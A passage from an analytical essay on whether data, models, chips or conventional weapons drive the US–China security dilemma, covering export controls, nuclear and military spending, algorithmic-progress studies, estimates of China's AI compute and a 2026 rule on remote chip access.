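McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves compute as the only foundation of the American lead. The administration had approved the sales partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia, which would make the controls less and less effective. McGuire replies that Huawei's weakness shows that the controls work. He says the company produces only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia, largely because equipment controls have kept Chinese factories at a generation of chipmaking that Nvidia last used in 2020.

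If so, selling H200s would give China something it can't make for itself. McGuire calculates that three million of them in 2026 would supply more computing power than Chinese factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. Divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, they would give each company 750,000 chips, enough for a data center nearly three times as powerful as the largest then operating. But the three million is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Six months later, Feith (2026) also defended export controls before the Senate Banking Committee, in *AI and the American Dream*.

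A weakness of the argument by elimination is that if China matches the United States in algorithms and talent, it can use them to get more out of the chips it has. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says this has already happened, and credits the Chinese company DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data. But McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint. Both can be true, since a laboratory that does well with few chips would usually do better with more.

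China's refusal to import some weaker American chips is harder for McGuire to explain. He thinks Beijing was probably bargaining for better chips or did not realize how few it could make itself. It may also have preferred a shortage to relying on a supplier that could cut it off.

### The trouble with a proxy

Gupta and Reddie see compute as only an unstable proxy for danger. They argue that because officials never defined the danger precisely, the limits had no firm basis in evidence and commercial interests could move them. When the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion framework, it cited burdens on industry and harm to diplomatic relations, but did not argue that any particular military risk had gone away. Gupta and Reddie say the H200 decision was also based on business interests and competitiveness.

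The limits have also moved the other way. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that controls meant for a few critical technologies have spread to large parts of the chip and computing industries. Without an agreed statement of what the controls should prevent, it's hard to show that either change was wrong.

Defenders can reply that a proxy the government can enforce may be better than a more accurate measure it can't. The United States can make the tests that Gupta and Reddie propose a condition of an American company's license. It can't send testers into a Chinese military laboratory, but it can stop a shipment of chips. Sastry and colleagues similarly argue that regulators have a better chance of catching models during training, because finished models run on relatively little hardware and spread as files. Even Gupta and Reddie's proposal would depend partly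 on chip thresholds for enforcement.

It is also unclear whether a better definition would have stopped the H200 sales. The administration approved them even though the chip's performance was public and far over the limit. Officials could also have overridden a limit based on tested capabilities, though they would have had to say which danger they were accepting.

This reply works only where training compute tracks the danger, and Sastry and colleagues concede that it often doesn't. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed people even though it used about a hundredth of the training compute of models like GPT-4. Biden's order therefore set a compute threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences than for other models. Researchers also removed the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with just $200 and one graphics processor.

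Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability each year. Sastry and colleagues answer that the compute needed to reach the frontier keeps rising, so chip controls can still affect who gets there first. That should reassure a state worried that a rival will have stronger AI, but it offers much less reassurance to one whose tanks are already within reach of drones running a small model.

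### What the chips are for

People who think chips matter most accept much of the argument that data and models do. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says the export controls "are not primarily about semiconductors themselves" but about advanced AI. Chips matter because of the models they train and run, much as Russia's railways mattered to Britain because of the army they could carry.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some of them propose controlling the chip supply chain as governments control fissile material. But unlike the enriched uranium in a bomb, chips are not part of the model they train. Once training ends, the weights can be copied elsewhere, and cutting off the supply of new chips will not bring them back. It can only limit how many copies a rival runs and what it trains next.

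Buchanan himself now describes the American lead in compute as a way to buy time. He notes that the British and French invented the tank, but the Germans worked out how to use it. He says "we get zero points" if the United States builds a lead in chips but its armed forces and intelligence agencies don't use the resulting models.

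## The case that weapons, production and organization still matter most

A third group of writers starts from an idea close to Buchanan's remark that the Germans used the tank better than its inventors did. These writers doubt that software or chips have become what states fear most in each other, and they give more weight to weapons, the factories that replace them and the organizations that fight with them. Most expect AI to change warfare a good deal, but they don't think it has displaced arms from the center of the security dilemma.

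### Nuclear arsenals and military budgets

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the view that software has displaced arms. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that nine states held about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Russia and the United States own roughly 83 percent of the stockpiled warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the total in military stockpiles about 130 warheads above the estimate for a year earlier.

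Nuclear weapons still produce the security dilemma Herz described. China has around 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. By January 2026 it had loaded hundreds of missiles into new silo fields in the north. SIPRI reports that nuclear advocates in the United States now want the country to deploy more warheads in response.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asks what a country would gain from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. He argues that a better model would not cancel out a nuclear arsenal. He reasons that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and that a single one getting through could do intolerable damage. No sensible government would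 therefore attempt a disarming strike, however good its planning software. If its models helped it destroy 99 percent of China's 620 warheads, six would remain.

The argument holds only as long as hiding warheads stays easier than finding them. SIPRI (2026) counts 34 of China's warheads as deployed and the rest as stored, so an attacker that located the storage sites would have an easier task than the total suggests. Chinese leaders would certainly fear software that could find those sites, because of what it could do to their arsenal. Weisiger also accepts that most countries have no nuclear weapons, and that those that do still quarrel over lesser interests.

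Military budgets also suggest that governments are still interested in conventional arms. World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, the highest level SIPRI (2026) has recorded. It rose 2.9 percent after inflation, the eleventh annual increase in a row. The United States spent $954 billion and China an estimated $336 billion.

Most of this money buys equipment and people. According to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), the average NATO member devoted 35 percent of its defense spending to personnel in 2025 and nearly 32 percent to equipment. In 2014 the figures were almost 60 percent and 13 percent, so the equipment share more than doubled as AI became important. Some of that share may pay for software, because NATO (2025) counts research and development for major equipment as equipment spending. In the U.S. Department of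 War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), procurement and research make up $756.8 billion, or 52.2 percent of the total. The request includes $65.8 billion for ships, $71.4 billion for nuclear forces and more than $74 billion for drones and defenses against them.

Budgets are weak evidence of what governments fear, however. A submarine costs billions of dollars and a copy of a model costs almost nothing, so most of the money would go to weapons even if governments feared models more. Purchases made with a particular rival in mind are better evidence. Japan spent 61 percent more on its military in 2025 than in 2016, which SIPRI attributes to concern about China and North Korea. In 2025 it mainly bought long-range strike weapons, including cruise missiles, and intelligence and surveillance systems. Taiwan's spending rose by 14 percent in 2025, the largest increase since at least 1988,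 as Chinese military drills around the island became more intense and complex. Both governments seem to be reacting to ships, aircraft and missiles, although surveillance systems are partly for collecting data.

### Having a technology and using it

The case also rests on what states can do with a new technology once they have it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a state's capacity to adopt a military innovation depends on money and organization. Money is the obstacle when each item is expensive and the technology has no commercial market to help cover the cost. Organization is the obstacle when the innovation requires new kinds of military units, careers and habits. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of money and reorganization, and few navies mastered them. Nuclear weapons were also very expensive but required less reorganization.

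By this reasoning, an army that downloads an open-weight model overcomes the financial obstacle at little cost but still faces the organizational one. Rich states would lose some of their usual advantage to younger or more desperate organizations.

*Losing the War of the Future* (Scharre, *Foreign Affairs*, 2026) gives several examples of organizations holding back military innovation. Britain pioneered aircraft carriers and had some of the best aircraft technology, but it put the Royal Air Force in charge of naval aviation and had fallen behind Japan and the United States by the Second World War. More recently, the US Navy turned its planned carrier drones into tankers that refuel crewed fighters, although a stealthy combat drone could have dramatically extended the carrier's reach. Scharre, who works at CNAS, thinks the Navy did this to save pilots' jobs. *Confronting the Barriers to AI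 Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study and identifies eight bottlenecks that the American military still has to overcome to adopt AI.

Scharre also cites the war scholar Stephen Biddle, who found that in land wars between 1956 and 1992, the two sides' military technology was on average less than three years apart. If so, something other than newer equipment must often have decided who won. It's doubtful how far this applies to AI, though, because three years is a much bigger gap between two models than between two tanks.

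Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks that with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the advantage goes to the country that spreads them through most of its economy, not to the one that dominates the newest industries, as many people assume. That spread takes decades and depends more on having many competent engineers than a few brilliant inventors. Japan led the world in several electronics industries in the 1980s, but the United States put computers to use more widely, and Japan did not overtake it. If AI develops in the same way, the quality of a rival's best laboratory is a poor guide to its future power, though this offers little reassurance to a government that fears an attack next year.

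Weapons may also be harder to copy than models. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli note that before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleship, the Dreadnought, within a few years. China has had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters, despite extensive espionage. The Gillis attribute the difference to the complexity of modern weapons. Blueprints are no longer enough, because much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of engineers and production teams who have built similar weapons before.

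Someone who steals a model's weights, by contrast, needs chips but not the developers' experience. If states most fear leads they can't close, they have more reason to fear stealth aircraft and submarines than models. But the Gillis count software as part of what makes modern weapons complex, so their argument does not show that hardware is harder to copy than software.

### Cheap prediction, scarce judgment

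In *Prediction and Judgment*, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2022) use economics to explain why organizations matter more as AI improves. A summary from Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, divides a decision into four parts: data about the situation, a prediction that interprets the data, a judgment about how best to act given one's goals and values, and the action. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which makes the good data and clear judgment used with it more valuable, just as cheaper printers raise the demand for ink.

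Prediction can't replace judgment. Suppose a model estimates an 80 percent chance that a truck is carrying missiles and a 20 percent chance that it is carrying food. If *p* is the probability of missiles and a commander thinks hitting a food truck is *k* times as bad as letting a missile truck escape, striking makes sense only if *p* is greater than *k*(1 − *p*), or equivalently *k*/(1 + *k*). At 80 percent, a commander who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad will strike, because the threshold is 50 percent, but one who thinks hitting the food truck is nine times as bad will hold fire, because the threshold is 90 percent.

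More photographs of trucks would improve the estimate of *p*, but they would not determine what *k* should be. If the model flags 1,000 trucks a day where analysts used to find 10, someone has to make 100 times as many of these choices, or set a rule in advance and accept its mistakes. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complex. They predict wars with a lot of uncertainty and organizational friction, and doubt that AI will bring rapid robotic wars or decisive shifts in power.

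Newer systems have complicated this argument, because language models can recommend a course of action as well as make predictions. Scharre reports that the US military used AI to prioritize targets and put together packages of strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. Someone still had to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be. But if one officer can make that decision once, in the instructions to a system, armed forces may need fewer people with good judgment than Goldfarb and Lindsay expected.

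One of their conclusions helps the other side of the debate, though like the argument for "good enough" models, it supports the case for data more than the case for models. They expect data and judgment to become attractive targets in strategic competition, so states would try to steal, spoil and protect data. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, also cites factors from both sides. He expects organization, culture and doctrine to shape AI's effect on the military balance, but names data and compute among the things that now make a country competitive.

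### Quantity, quality and the ironclads

States competed over the quality of their arms long before AI. In *Arms Races*, Huntington (1958) distinguished races in quantity, in which each side adds more of what it already has, from races in quality, in which each side replaces its weapons with new and more effective kinds. France and Germany were in a quantity race when they added soldiers between 1871 and 1914.

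Samuel Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, thought arms races in quality were less likely to end in war than races in quantity. He argued that in a quantity race, the side with more resources and determination pulls ahead and rarely loses its lead, while the cost to both sides keeps growing. In a quality race, every new weapon makes the old stock less valuable, so the side that was behind gets another chance and the rivals tend toward equality. Costs need not rise either, as long as the new weapons replace the old ones.

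When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editor listed 13 races. The five that had ended in war were all at least partly races in quantity. The editor also pointed out that a government that seriously intends to fight will buy large numbers of existing weapons. In that case, the plan to fight would explain both the quantity race and the war.

The mid-nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France is a good test of Huntington's ideas. For almost a century the French navy had been about two-thirds as strong as the British. In the 1850s France put its effort into steam warships and then into ironclads (wooden or iron ships with armor plating). The British Admiralty kept building unarmored wooden ships through 1860, and in 1861 it asked for more money for timber than ever before.

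| Date | Type of ship | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Sailing ships of the line | 73 | 45 |
| 1858 | Steam ships of the line | 29 | 29 |
| May 1861 | Ironclads built or under construction | 7 | 15 |
| February 1863 | Ironclads ready for action | 4 | 4 |
| 1866 | Ironclads | 19 | 13 |

As Huntington's theory predicts, innovation helped the weaker side. France had at least parity with Britain in ironclads from 1860 to 1865, even though Britain had more coal and iron. Also consistent with the theory, British naval spending fell from almost £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867. But British shipyards outbuilt the French, and by 1866 the ratio was back to about three to two in Britain's favor. A quality race keeps rivals level only if new designs arrive faster than the richer side can mass-produce the previous ones.

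Developers now replace leading AI models within months, so rivals in AI might stay level for longer than Britain and France did. But a state with many more chips can run many more copies of whatever model is current, and those chips would be the equivalent of Britain's shipyards.

The ironclad was still a ship, however, so the case does not show states competing over something other than weapons. Huntington himself thought the object of competition had changed before. Under mercantilism, governments sought money because they could turn it into military power. In the eighteenth century they wanted territory, because more land meant more people and therefore bigger armies. Armaments and industry became more important only in the nineteenth century. People who say that competition over technology is nothing new still have to explain why the object couldn't change again.

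Huntington observed that rivals usually concentrate on the kind of force with which they can do each other the most harm. This suggests a way to tell whether data, models and algorithms have replaced hardware at the core of the security dilemma. For the United States and the Soviet Union in 1958, the most harmful force was nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them, and it probably still is among today's nuclear powers.

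### What a lead in AI would be worth

Scharre argues that drones and AI will not give the United States a lasting military advantage because they spread too widely. Its earlier leads came from stealth and precision-guided weapons. Cheap drones need no special technology, and AI comes from commercial companies whose innovations soon reach other countries. He puts Chinese models only a few months behind American ones, partly because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models. He therefore thinks that being the first armed force to adopt a capability matters more than being the first country to develop it.

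Production also matters in his account. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring only 50,000. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that American superiority will wear away during long operations if enemies adapt faster and mass-produce equipment and munitions more effectively.

But Scharre only partly supports the view that weapons matter most. He compares computing power today to manufacturing capacity in the industrial age. He wants tighter controls on selling chips to China because the side with more chips can use more AI, even if both sides have equally good models. He also says that measures of sensors, computers, networks and algorithms are now far more important than counts of ships and aircraft. His argument supports the view that lasting advantage comes from chips rather than models.

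Weisiger expects that a country that developed AGI first would gain real military advantages, but he thinks they are uncertain and easy to overstate. One reason is that competent enemies avoid being predictable. Suppose an attacker can advance along a northern or a southern road, and the defender has enough troops to block only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker will find the road it picks open half the time, however intelligent its planner is.

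This changes if the attacker can see which road the defender has blocked. Better sensors and data could then achieve what better reasoning can't, which supports Grossman and Goldman's emphasis on data. Weisiger grants that an AGI that made the battlefield transparent would be a significant advantage, but he replies that every innovation prompts countermeasures. In Ukraine, for example, drones have led both sides to use jamming and nets. Heavy firepower would also destroy many of the drones and other machines an AGI fought with. The army using the AGI would need constant replacements, and the speed of resupply would limit what the AGI could accomplish.

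Weisiger thinks cyberattacks are where AGI would most plausibly far outperform people, but he argues that even there it would have no reliable way into systems that are cut off from outside networks. He wrote this in November 2025. Scharre recounts that Anthropic later delayed the release of its Mythos model for fear that attackers would use it. That decision makes the cyber threat look more serious, but it doesn't show that AI could reliably get into isolated systems.

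He concludes that pursuing military AI will be destabilizing only if leaders overestimate how large or immediate its effect will be. This is a large exception in Jervis's theory, as Europe before 1914 shows.

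## Can better algorithms make up for fewer chips?

If a state could get equally good AI from far fewer chips, its rivals would gain little by counting its chips or blocking its purchases. Better algorithms do save compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

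But a state with plenty of chips can use better algorithms too, so they make up for a shortage of chips only if they help the side with fewer chips more, or if that side keeps its best methods to itself. Of two relevant studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one compares hundreds of finished models, and the other retrains small models with and without particular inventions.

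### What made the best models better

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It lists each model's developer, release date and score, corrected for lucky guesses, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of ability. Training compute is calculated by multiplying the number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data, and then by six. For example, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 2 trillion fragments takes about 8.4 × 10²³ calculations to train.

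They then fitted this equation to the data:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Log-odds express a percentage in a form that keeps predictions from exceeding 100. A model that scores 80 percent has odds of 4 to 1, so its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to a model's log-odds. The period term measures progress that all developers share, such as published techniques. The developer term measures what one company does better than others across all its models (the "secret sauce"), and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

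Mertens and colleagues can use the equation to express any advantage as an amount of compute. For example, the period term rose by 0.69 between the earliest and latest models. Since a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. Meanwhile, the compute used to train the best model grew almost 5,000-fold.

The table shows how much each term contributed to two changes. First, the best available model's score rose from 30.2 percent (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 84.6 percent (OpenAI's GPT-4.5). Second, the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 percent shrank from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

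| Contribution to the change in log-odds (rounded) | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| **Total** | **+2.5** | **+0.1** |

At the frontier, extra compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement. The individual model's entry is negative because GPT-4.5 used compute less efficiently than OpenAI's models usually do. Overall, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute.

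Developers can, however, reach a fixed score with far less compute than before. Minitron 4B matched Flan UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and company skill contributed roughly equally to the saving. When small developers are also counted, the saving was almost 8,000-fold. The 50-fold figure may overstate the contribution of algorithms, though, because Nvidia made Minitron 4B by compressing a larger model, which also took compute to train.

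Compute is also a poor predictor of how ordinary models score. It explains only about a third of the differences in score among all 809 models, and nearly half the differences are specific to the individual model. Even after allowing for who made each model and when, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

The developer term doesn't show whether data or algorithms matter more, because it covers both. A company may do well because of clever engineering, better training data, or stronger "teacher" models whose outputs it trains on. The estimates for individual companies are also unreliable. DeepSeek has a reputation for efficiency, but its estimate is only 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers, compared with 60.5 times for Microsoft. The DeepSeek estimate is also too imprecise to rule out no advantage.

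The findings are also limited as a guide to the present because the data end in March 2025 and the main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of these models, they found that frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor.

### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures algorithms by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old one. If the old method takes 1,000 hours on a chip to reach a certain accuracy and the new one takes 100, the gain is 10. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the total gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced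 it.

Researchers first ran ablation experiments, replacing components of a small modern language model with older versions, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the replacements less than doubled the compute needed. Together, all the improvements tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with a pre-2017 design, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

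This left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they ran scaling experiments to see whether some inventions help more in larger models. They trained models at a range of sizes using the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, the LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as an early transformer.

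Developers also learned to better balance a model's size with the amount of text they train it on, which gave another 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold gain in the paper's revised figures. The smaller improvements made since 2017 gave about the same gain at every size tested.

Algorithmic gains that grow with scale favor whoever has more compute. Suppose one developer has 100 units of compute and another has 1. A newly published method lets 1 unit do the work of 10 and 100 units do the work of 10,000. Both developers benefit, but the gap between them grows from 100-fold to 1,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at very small scales, algorithms might have improved only 20-fold over a decade in which chips improved 32-fold.

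A developer with few chips may also have trouble discovering such methods. If a method helps only in large models, a laboratory that can run only small tests may see little benefit and drop it. Chip controls could therefore slow a rival's research on algorithms as well as its training runs. Cunningham and colleagues likewise list compute for experiments among the possible bottlenecks in AI research.

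More chips may lead to better algorithms in another way, because AI systems now do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this could make progress accelerate without extra people or chips if each one-point rise on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the current figure at about 9 percent, but say it has been increasing. If it reaches 15 percent, a state with enough chips to run many AI systems as researchers might no longer have to wait for its rival's engineers to run out of ideas.

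The main weakness of the MIT experiments is their small scale. The largest model had about 29 million weights, and GPT-3 had roughly 6,000 times as many. The factor of 352 is an extrapolation, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The experiments also did not test better training data or inventions after 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the later shift to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, though such models cost much more to run.

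The two studies seem to disagree about small models. Mertens and colleagues found large, rapid savings in computing power below the frontier, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms improve slowly at small scales. Both could be right if the recent savings came largely from better data and from teacher models, which Gundlach and colleagues left out of their experiments. In that case, developers with few chips have relied partly on what developers with many chips produced.

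### A developer with 7 percent of the compute

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, compares one of China's largest AI data centers with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the American site's computing capacity. With the equation from Mertens and colleagues, we can roughly estimate how such a gap would affect a model.

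Suppose two developers use equally good methods, but one trains its model with 7 percent of the other's compute. The model trained with more compute scores 80 percent, or log-odds of 1.39. The base-10 logarithm of 0.07 is −1.15, and multiplying it by 0.79 gives a reduction of 0.91 in log-odds. That leaves the other model with log-odds of about 0.47, or a score of 62 percent. To reach 80 percent without more chips, its developer would have to use the ones it has about 14 times as efficiently, since 1 divided by 0.07 is roughly 14.

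The 62 percent estimate depends on which models are included. Among the larger models from major developers, ten times as much compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, and the developer with less compute would score about 70 percent. It would still need a 14-fold improvement to catch up.

A factor of 14 is well within the range of efficiency differences that Mertens and colleagues found among individual models, so a developer with fewer chips could catch up on one test. But it would need methods its rival lacks. If both adopt the same published technique, the gap stays the same when the technique helps them equally and grows when it works better at large scale.

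The example assumes that a data center's entire capacity goes into training one model, but developers also need compute for experiments and for serving users. It leaves out differences in data and how long each model can reason before answering. It also measures the gap in test points, which have no fixed military value. A model that scores 62 percent may be good enough to sort tanks from trucks but useless for planning a cyberattack.

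### How many chips China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use, at home or abroad. It converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100.

| Where the compute comes from | H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
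| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centers abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

China's total is about an eighth of the world's supply. A separate estimate, based on how much compute China's models need, gave almost the same number. The figures for smuggling and renting are still largely guesswork. One case involving $2.6 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips raised the smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

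China's own factories can't yet replace the foreign chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip has only about a seventh of the rated computing power of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei's total would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's (the equivalent of 880,000 H100 chips against 23 million). Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

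The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei has been using up its stocks of foreign-made memory, and with only Chinese-made memory its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as China makes for it, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. By then its weaker chips would also hold it back, because its supplier can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's can.

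These estimates compare peak speeds, which exaggerates the gap for some jobs and understates it for others. How fast a finished model runs often depends more on how fast the chip moves data than on how fast it calculates. Huawei's new chip may match Nvidia's B300 on data speed per dollar. Huawei also links far more chips into a single system than Nvidia does. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its customers probably get a smaller share of the advertised speed.

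### What Chinese developers have done with permitted chips

DeepSeek and Tencent both trained capable models on chips the export rules allowed, but those chips were American and some were very good. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia's H800, which Chinese companies could buy until October 2023, computed about as fast as the H100 and differed mainly in its slower links to other chips. The later H20 had about 15 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's H200, but its high memory bandwidth made it arguably better than the H100 for running trained models.

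Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that more than 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware came out only in January 2024. DeepSeek also used Nvidia chips, and Tencent planned to run its models on Huawei chips and save its Nvidia chips for training. These companies have shown that engineers can achieve a lot with second-best chips, but they have not shown that advanced chips are unnecessary.

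The United States has since permitted sales of better chips to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect by allowing case-by-case review of these sales. A strong Chinese model trained on H200s would be weaker evidence that algorithms can make up for limited hardware than one trained on H20s.

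Falling prices are better evidence that efficiency can make up for fewer chips. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, roughly 750 times less. Better chips and lower profit margins may explain part of the drop, but the lower prices mean that a country with few chips can soon afford to run models that only the richest developers could run a year or two earlier.

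Chinese developers are still making efficiency gains. In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (weights). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports the company's claim that a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. Yet Z.AI is building its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about three trillion. It seems to regard better design as a reason to build larger models rather than a substitute for them.

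### The November 2026 rule as a natural experiment

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could still rent American chips abroad, as Lennart Heim had noted. Shipping such chips to the companies' own foreign offices was harder, because the sender has needed a license since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, passes on a report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot. ChinaTalk had doubted that rented chips were much use for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances, but that doubt now looks mistaken.

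The US government moved to limit such rentals with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule filed on November 16 and effective three days later. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center now needs a license if they know the center will give Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power. Officials will consider applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt. The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the government fears the chips will be diverted from there.

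The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Cornelißen equates this to about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At the training speed that Sastry and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would take almost three years to train GPT-4. The same chips could do the calculations that Mertens and colleagues count for Minitron 4B in about three hours. The rule therefore puts leading models out of reach of a single rented site but leaves ample computing power for small ones.

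The same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's diffusion framework, including its export control on model weights, which the government had never enforced. The government was tightening its controls on chips at the same time.

The rule restricts chips without making Chinese engineers less skilled, so it is a kind of natural experiment. If better algorithms can easily replace chips, Chinese developers should carry on at about the same pace; otherwise, their models should come out later or be weaker.

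The first reports suggest delays. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. People familiar with the matter told Reuters (via The Business Times) that the company then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but that the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, which would put its next flagship, Kimi K4, in mid-2027.

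A second change makes the results hard to interpret. American companies were making it harder to copy their models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. One of the people familiar with Z.AI's plans blamed the delay partly on these safeguards. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the government and American AI companies as clamping down together. Chinese developers were also adapting. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

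The timing suggests that the rule had little to do with the missed November date. It took effect only on November 19, and data centers already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The longer delays are forecasts by unnamed insiders, and the one for Moonshot assumes a complete loss of access, which may never happen. Comparing companies that relied on rented chips with those that didn't will be a better test after February, though licenses, smuggling and legal purchases of H200s could still soften the rule's effect.

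Either explanation for the delays undermines the idea that Chinese developers had made up for their lack of chips with algorithms alone. Under the first, they depended on renting American chips, and under the second, they depended on copying American models, which took a lot of chips to train. But the second explanation would also mean that chip controls alone were not enough, since Chinese companies could obtain part of what the chips had produced without having the chips.

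China's chip shortage may also limit the use of finished models. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November DeepSeek cut off long conversations and set daily limits for users who don't pay, to save computing power. A more efficient model gets more use out of the same chips, but demand can grow faster than efficiency.

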